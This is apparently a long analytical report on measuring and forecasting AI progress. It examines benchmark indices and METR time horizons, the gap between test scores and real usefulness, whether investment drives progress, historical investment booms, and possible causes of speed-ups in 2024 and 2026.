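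### Indices that rise together

Two indices can agree because they share an error. Suppose that general ability rises by 4 points in a year, and that training for coding tests adds another 6 points to any index made up mostly of such tests. Two such indices would both rise by 10. They would also agree if general ability hadn't risen at all, because both would then rise by 6, so their agreement doesn't show that general ability rose. A third coding index would have the same error, so an analyst would need a measure that training for coding tests doesn't affect.

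The link between the ECI and the time horizon is stronger than the link between the time horizon and most individual benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models METR had tested to find the formula

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58),

and checked it on the remaining models. That check is the source of the 85% figure for how much of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon the index explains. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. SWE-bench Verified did worse than a constant guess would have, although it also tests software skills, so shared coding tasks are probably not the whole reason for the agreement.

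However, the ECI and METR's tests cover many of the same models from the same few companies. If those companies all began to train more heavily for tasks with checkable answers, both measures would rise even if other skills did not improve. The formula also turns small differences in score into large differences in time horizon. The ten models that Ho and colleagues rated highest were within about 0.2 units of each other, which the formula converts to a twofold difference in time horizon.

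### Trends over time

A chart of scores against dates doesn't show what caused the scores to change, so people with different theories can use it to support different forecasts. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Like Kokotajlo, its author expects growth to slow again as RL takes up more of the compute, but someone who thought AI had begun to speed up its own development could accept the same measurements.

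The trend can also change because the test has changed. With METR's January 2026 task collection, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165.3 days to 130.8, which raised the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year (METR, 2026). METR had re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new values lay within the old margins of error. A forecaster looking for a new driver of the faster growth might have been explaining a change in the tasks. Apparent breaks in the ECI trend need the same caution.

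### Do better scores mean more useful AI?

If higher scores reflect general improvement, results in real work should improve too. METR (2026) tested this for coding in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. Four maintainers of three projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

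Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests.

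Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. Unlike human programmers, the models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, and METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of the failures. So the study shows that the score overstated how usable the code was, but not that the models couldn't write acceptable code.

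In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. A forecaster who had inferred from those scores that AI would speed up these developers would have been wrong.

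In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that AI sped developers up instead of slowing them down. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though the margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR considered the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. If AI would have helped most with those tasks, the trial underestimated its benefit.

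Comparing two AI models avoids this difficulty, since nobody has to work without AI. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and they spent eight hours making a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The better model very probably caused the difference. But the study covered only one task with an easily measured goal, so it doesn't show how much Fable 5 would help with less well-defined research.

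*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on a wider range of work, using real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects, although leading models could solve most SWE-bench Verified problems at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

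The early coding scores were therefore a poor guide to how much freelance work AI could do, but they correctly indicated that the amount would increase. The rise in the Remote Labor Index is also good evidence that recent progress isn't limited to tasks that a program can grade. Still, a freelance project has written instructions and a clear end, unlike much of what employees do.

Models did less well on such work in other tests from November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. In the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time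 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026) gives the largest estimate of the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. For the same models at 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

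Naam attributes much of the gap to a selection effect. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, which excludes most of the confusion in ordinary work. But the two kinds of figure may not measure the same thing. Naam also discusses the objection that some of employees' requests are impossible. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% success. The 80% horizon is particularly sensitive to this, so a 33-fold gap doesn't mean that benchmarks exaggerate ability 33-fold.

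### Are benchmarks still good enough for forecasting?

Benchmarks can be useful for prediction even when they mislead people about causes. Ho and colleagues' single capability number explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. A model that is good at one kind of test is usually good at others, so forecasters lose less than they might expect by using a simple index. The AI Futures Project, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

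Cotra's experience supports this, because the long-run trend correctly predicted large gains and, if anything, understated them. In January 2026, the trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she forecast 24 hours because growth might have sped up. After seeing Opus 4.6 the following month, she thought even 24 hours was much too low and guessed the true figure would be over 100 hours.

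Forecasts of AI's practical effects are more difficult because they also depend on whether the gap between scores and usefulness stays the same. If maintainers always accepted half of the code that passed the tests, a forecaster could divide the scores by two. In METR's study, the maintainers' scores improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, which would mean the gap is widening, but METR calls this weak evidence. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Naam argues that the gap is growing, based on OpenAI's figures from June to October 2026, but five months is a short period for judging a trend.

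### How a benchmark can cause progress

Benchmarks do cause progress in one way, by giving developers something to aim for. A new benchmark can change what researchers work on. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, became the basis of an annual competition in 2010. When a neural network won by a wide margin in 2012, many researchers abandoned other methods of recognising images. ImageNet also supplied the network's training photographs, so part of its influence came from better data.

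Reinforcement learning has probably strengthened this effect. If a program can grade a task, developers can use similar tasks both to test a model and to train it. Newsroom America notes that RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. A reliable way to grade such work could therefore speed up progress on it. Aiming at a benchmark also tends to make it a less reliable indicator, as Goodhart's law predicts.

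The driver in these cases is the research and training that developers direct towards the benchmark. Some of that effort would otherwise have gone into other skills, so a new benchmark may speed up one kind of progress and slow down another. An organisation with many comparable sets of tasks could measure the effect by publishing a random selection of the sets and keeping the rest secret. If models later improved faster on the published sets, publication would be the likely cause. The organisation could use secret tasks that test the same skills as the published ones to check whether the improvement extended beyond the published tasks.

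## Does investment drive AI progress or follow it?

Investment and AI progress very probably cause each other. Money pays for the chips and researchers that make models better, and better models attract customers and more investment. Nobody has measured how strong each effect is.

### From money to models

Money can improve a model only after a company has turned it into working computers. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long this takes:

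| What the company has to do | Size of its compute investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
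| Pay for a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds a delay of about a year. Installing the chips takes a few more weeks or months, and researchers then need time to run experiments and train a model. Epoch AI expected these delays to slow the growth of compute, because investors would want to see the returns on one step before paying for a larger one. OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth about $15 billion, would have reached $1 trillion around 2030 on its existing trend, but only around 2035 with the delays.

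Spending has not slowed yet. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

Companies can avoid some of the delay by renting computers already installed by others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one data centre built by its competitor xAI and part of another. But Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors compute on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute on long ones. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of this short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half its compute spending.

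### Is money the limit?

If investors will lend as much as AI companies can use, more money won't speed up progress much until chips and power become easier to get. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines this using Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in US infrastructure. At the time the company had annualised revenue of less than $9 billion.

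Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Other lenders provided about $15.2 billion for five data centres, and Google covers part of the risk.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, but a write-up in The Information of a panel discussion calls capital the main bottleneck and puts the investment needed by 2030 at close to $7 trillion. The panelists were executives from three smaller cloud companies, which may find it harder to borrow than Anthropic does with Broadcom and Google backing it. Lenders did value that support, charging 8.5% on the debt that Broadcom didn't cover and 5.75% on most of the debt it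 did, although part of the difference comes from the order in which lenders get repaid.

Money may become the limit later. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, which they can do for only a few more years. Epoch AI calculates that after that, fourfold yearly growth would require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Investment could therefore go from being a weak driver of progress to a strong one within a few years.

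### How much of the money reaches research?

The largest investment figures are a poor measure of spending on research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the biggest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital expenditures in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that some of this kind of spending pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance. Companies also use many of the chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Rental prices for chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, so part of the extra spending bought no extra compute.

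AI companies can also leave the money they raise unspent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. A forecaster who counted each funding round in the year it was announced would be counting most of that money before it was spent.

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain than the others, which come from official filings.

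| Share of operating expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | Included above | 27% | 15% |

Anthropic has since reported spending $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

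A larger research budget doesn't always mean a larger final training run. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. A forecaster who tracked only final runs would have thought OpenAI was cutting back.

Compute used to serve customers isn't simply lost to research, because customers pay for it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic earned about two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026.

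### From models back to money

Anthropic's accounts also show how better models can lead to more investment. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute spending | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | −$1.7 billion |
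| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | Nearly $10 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Epoch AI reports that demand for leading language models grew very rapidly in early 2026, especially for coding and for tasks that AI agents carry out on their own. When Anthropic raised $30 billion that February, its chief financial officer said the fundraising reflected customers' "incredible demand" and would pay for further models. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were less competitive, though seasonal demand may also have contributed.

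Compute spending did not slow with revenue in the third quarter, which suggests that it depends on expectations as well as current sales. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic could hardly pay for all this unless its business kept growing, so the commitments partly reflect expected progress. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply Anthropic with compute, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it, which makes it even harder to treat investment as a separate cause.

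Investment can come before growth without causing it, because investors act on expectations. Lenders arranged much of the debt for Anthropic's $50 billion plan in early 2026, just before the company's revenue jumped, but most of the new computers arrived too late to explain the jump. The lenders are releasing the money for the chips in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, with some $24 billion due by summer 2027.

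### Why a regression overstates the effect

Two equations show what happens when causation runs both ways. Let *P* be progress and *I* be investment in a given year, each measured relative to its usual level:

P = a·I + u

I = b·P + v

Here *a* is the effect of investment on progress, and *b* is the effect of progress on investment. The term *u* stands for other causes of progress, such as a lucky discovery, and *v* for other causes of investment, such as interest rates. Suppose that *u* and *v* are unrelated, that *a* and *b* are not negative, and that a·b is less than 1. Solving the equations gives

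I = (b·u + v) / (1 − a·b) and P = (u + a·v) / (1 − a·b).

A lucky discovery raises *u*, and so raises investment as well as progress. A regression of progress on investment credits some of this progress to the money. If *U* and *V* are the variances of *u* and *v*, the regression finds

estimated effect = (a·V + b·U) / (V + b²·U).

With invented values of *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.5 and *U* = *V* = 1, the estimate is 0.7/1.25, or 0.56, nearly three times the true effect of 0.2. If investment had no effect at all, the estimate would still be 0.4. The error shrinks when investment varies mainly for reasons other than AI progress. With *V* = 9 and the other original values, the estimate is 0.25.

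An outside shock can reveal the true value of *a*. Suppose inflation unrelated to AI raises interest rates, lowering *v* by 1 and leaving *u* unchanged. Investment falls by 1/0.9, or 1.11, and progress by 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. Dividing the fall in progress by the fall in investment gives 0.2, which is *a*. Similarly, an important discovery that cost almost nothing would reveal *b*, because it would raise progress first and investment only in response.

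Testing whether investment drives AI progress requires a shock that changes investment without affecting progress in any other way. A fall in AI companies' shares after disappointing new models would not qualify, because the fall would be a response to news about progress. A banking crisis that began in another industry would be better, although it might also affect progress by making researchers easier to hire. Chip export controls are less suitable because they limit what money can buy.

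Timing also makes it hard to test whether investment drives progress. A 2017 US law required companies, from 2022, to spread their tax deductions for research over several years. This made research more expensive for reasons unrelated to AI, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 started an investment boom large enough to hide any effect. Even without such a boom, a change in investment might take one to three years to affect new models, because data centres take time to build.

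Economists have used outside shocks to study the effects of research funding in other fields. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health, whose ranking rules gave some research areas extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise. An additional $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. Sabrina Howell (2017) compared small companies that narrowly won an energy research grant with those that narrowly missed one. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later receiving venture capital and increased its patents and revenue.

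Both studies make it plausible that money speeds up AI research, but their figures can't be applied to companies spending billions of dollars a quarter. No comparable study of leading AI companies seems to exist. One would be difficult to do because there are only a handful of these companies and the same financial shocks affect them all.

### The Fifth Generation project

Large investments have sometimes produced much less than investors or governments expected. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. Its researchers wanted to do this with programs written as logical rules, running on many processors at once. The project spent more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million.

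The researchers built fast parallel machines for logical reasoning, along with programming languages and software to run on them. But the machines could not converse or translate as planned, and few people wanted to buy them because ordinary computers were improving quickly and cost less. By 1992 the ministry was offering the software free to anyone.

The money bought faster logical reasoning, but slow reasoning was not the main obstacle to understanding language or pictures. Today's investors have better evidence that their spending is useful, because training experiments have shown that more compute improves language models. The improvements may still not be worth their cost.

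The project also led other governments to spend more. Britain set up the £350 million Alvey programme, and the US military started its Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. The American programme missed many of its goals, but it paid for early work on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University. Japan's investment may therefore have contributed more to progress by prompting competitors to spend than through its own machines.

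### The telecommunications build-out

Telecommunications companies had the opposite problem in the late 1990s. Their technology worked, but customers didn't need so much of it. In the five years after the US deregulated the industry in 1996, companies invested more than $500 billion, mostly borrowed, in fibre-optic cables, switches and wireless networks because they expected Internet traffic to grow enormously.

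Many relied on a widely repeated claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 2,000-fold in three years. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs found that it was doubling roughly once a year, or eightfold in three years. Engineers were also learning to send many colours of light through a single fibre, so each cable could carry far more. By 2001 only a few per cent of the long-distance fibre in the US was in use. Prices collapsed, and the network companies Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

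The cables remained in the ground, and later owners bought them cheaply. The spare capacity helped make video streaming and cloud computing affordable. A forecaster could have correctly predicted faster networks from the investment, but would have been wrong to treat it as evidence of demand.

AI companies now use some of the same financial arrangements. Telecommunications equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products and lost much of it when the customers failed. Broadcom has taken on a similar risk by guaranteeing Anthropic's payments, with a reported maximum exposure of $29 billion. But AI compute was scarce in 2026, whereas most of the new fibre sat unused. AI chips also become outdated much sooner than cables, so if demand fell, the buildings and power connections would probably be more useful to later owners than the chips.

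## What caused the recent speed-ups in AI progress?

By some measures, AI progress has sped up twice in recent years. In 2024, the scores of the best models began to rise about twice as fast as before. In 2026, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall about seven times as fast, a few months after Anthropic's models had started to improve more quickly on benchmarks. Training models to reason very probably caused the 2024 speed-up. The causes of the later changes are less certain and may differ between the two companies.

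### The 2024 speed-up

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI tested whether the change was real by comparing eight possible trends, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It judged each trend by how well it forecast later models' results on four measures: the ECI, the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. On every measure except WeirdML, two separate straight lines gave the best forecasts, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with higher scores and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so it is still uncertain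 how fast progress has become.

The result suggests that reasoning models caused the speed-up, but it doesn't show what made them better. Within a few months, developers began to use much more RL, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computation for each answer. The new models combined these changes, so a trend line can't show how much each contributed. Better pretraining was probably not the cause, at least at OpenAI, where GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's data that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and the training done after pretraining.

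WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not used RL to train models for this kind of work. The measures that did show a speed-up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. We would expect this pattern if RL was the main cause. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

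If most of the gains had come from using more computation for each answer, developers might not be able to afford the same rate of progress for long. A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests checking whether the cost of running the models is growing faster than their time horizon. If the time horizon grows eightfold while the cost of each attempt doubles, the cost per hour of human work falls by three-quarters, so higher spending alone can't explain the improvement.

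The estimated date of the break is puzzling, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after April. The method of fitting may explain this. Suppose that scores rise by 6 points a year, jump by 3 points when reasoning models arrive, and then rise by 12 points a year. If an analyst fits two lines that have to meet, the second line reaches back to meet the first when

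6t = 3 + 12t,

which gives t = −0.5, or six months before the reasoning models arrived. A forecaster who looked for something that happened in April 2024 could therefore be looking in the wrong month.

A measurement artefact is a less likely explanation for the 2024 speed-up. Measured time horizons rise too easily between about 2 and 30 minutes, but GPT-4 was already in that range in 2023, and o3 had passed it by April 2025. Growth should have looked slower as models left the range, but it looked faster.

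### OpenAI's loss since February 2026

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is less reliable than the change itself, because the earlier rate was close to zero. If the true earlier rate had been 0.04, the same fall in 2026 would be a fourfold speed-up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four- to tenfold, depending on how the trend is fitted.

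Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a new way of splitting text into tokens, which it introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.50, for a total of 50. If the new method splits the passage into 90 longer tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the total stays at 50 but the average rises to 50/90, or 0.56, so the model looks worse. This error could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the earlier rate look too low, but it wouldn't make loss fall in 2026. The researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code was small.

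Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two curves aren't directly comparable because the companies used different text.

The ECI and METR's capability index show no break to match OpenAI's. In a research note of December 5, METR staff suggested, only as a hypothesis, that benchmark scores depend both on how well a base model predicts text (measured by its loss) and on how well the finished model uses a long answer to work through a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better use of long answers adds 13 points to an index in 2025 and lower loss adds 2, while in 2026 long answers add 3 and lower loss adds 12. The index rises by 15 points in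 both years even though the main cause has changed, so a steady trend can hide a change in its drivers.

### Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports these estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 than between March 2024 and that month:

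| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR considered two reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

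METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, and if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR is more confident in its finding that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, which Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR also thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025.

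Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it from the published quotation.

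Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement and METR's "about twice" are therefore closer than they seem.

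### Rival explanations for 2026

The main explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| AI helps researchers | Progress keeps speeding up as models improve, first at companies whose staff use the best models |
| Delayed pretraining work arrived at once | Loss falls quickly for a while, then more slowly once the company has caught up |
| A jump in model size | Scores rise once, mainly for the larger models, and then return to the old rate |
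| RL reached one company later than another | Each company speeds up once, mostly on tasks a program can check, with little change in loss |
| Measurement artefact | The speed-up disappears when researchers change the test or the scale |

Delayed work is a good explanation for OpenAI's loss. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI president Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI had solved these problems, it could also use spare compute for several larger training runs in quick succession.

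A rough calculation shows that OpenAI's research may not have sped up at all. Suppose that two years of improvements weren't used in any model, and then all of them were added within nine months, along with nine months of new work. Loss would fall by 2.75 years' worth of progress in those nine months. At the new rate, loss actually fell by about 0.117 in nine months, which implies an underlying rate of 0.043 a year. Before that, loss had fallen by about 0.088 in four years. If nearly all of that fall came in the two years without pretraining problems, the rate in those years was 0.044 a year. The two rates are this close partly by luck, since there are only 13 models, but steady research could have produced a curve much like OpenAI's.

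If this explanation is right, OpenAI's loss will soon fall more slowly. Mowshowitz notes that an unreleased OpenAI model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, the company's best released model, so that hasn't happened yet. Delayed work at OpenAI also can't explain why Anthropic's models improved faster.

A jump in model size might explain part of Anthropic's speed-up. In 2026 the company introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its Opus models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found a good fit if progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9. This is compatible with METR's argument against a jump as the *only* change, because progress also speeds up. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute, but dprkay thinks this might leave room for one unusually large model.

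However, dprkay's graph is one of several that fit the same few scores. A line through the Opus models alone rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for Mythos. Opus would soon overtake Mythos if both lines continued. Opus may be rising faster because Anthropic used Mythos to help train the smaller models, which would let them catch up for a while. dprkay guesses that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. Hiring may also have contributed, since two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment called it a major factor.

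### One speed-up per company

The 2024 and 2026 speed-ups could also be the same change happening at two companies at different times. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous nostalgebraist argues that the industry's 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast and overtook the others, so the industry's best scores were OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they also began to improve about twice as fast. Large-scale RL might have caused both changes and reached Anthropic later.

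An invented example shows how the industry's best score can be misleading. Company A improves by 4 points a year through year 2 and by 8 points a year after that. Company B improves by 5 points a year through year 4 and by 10 points a year after that.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Best score | Rise in best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 104 | 105 | 105 | 5 |
| 2 | 108 | 110 | 110 | 5 |
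| 3 | 116 | 115 | 116 | 6 |
| 4 | 124 | 120 | 124 | 8 |
| 5 | 132 | 130 | 132 | 8 |
| 6 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 8 |
| 7 | 148 | 150 | 150 | 10 |

A single improvement spreads from one company to the other, so each doubles its pace once and the industry's pace rises from 5 points a year to 10. A forecaster who saw the best score speed up after year 2, and then saw company B double its pace after year 4, might wrongly conclude that progress had doubled twice. They would then expect 20 points a year and look for a cause that keeps growing stronger. Company B's speed-up has no effect on the best score for two years, because company A is still ahead. This could be one reason why the ECI shows no break in 2026.

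Epoch AI's scores fit the argument reasonably well. Anthropic's best score rose steadily by about 12 points a year, from 126.6 in February 2024 to 134.1 that October and 143.8 in August 2025. OpenAI's best score rose by only 3 points in the 17 months to August 2024, from 125.8 to 128.9, and then by 21 points in a year. However, the older models' scores have wide margins of error, and the original GPT-4's could be anywhere from about 115 to 133.

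The explanation has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, well before its speed-up. RL could still be the cause if Anthropic only began to use it on a large scale later that year, but outsiders don't know when that happened. Second, Kaplan says that large-scale RL raised capabilities with almost no change in loss. If Anthropic's loss did fall faster in 2026, something other than RL must have contributed.

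A related effect can make total revenue grow faster each year even if no company's growth speeds up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in the total moved towards tenfold as Anthropic's share rose. Suppose one company earns $90 million and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

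### Is more code a sign of faster research?

If AI is helping researchers, they should be getting more done. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research, but in a METR note Kwa tries to estimate how much more productive the researchers must have become.

Kwa starts with a standard economic formula in which research output depends on both code and other work, such as planning experiments. If code output grows by a factor M, other work stays the same and researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, productivity grows by

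U = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, productivity rises by √8, or 2.83 times.

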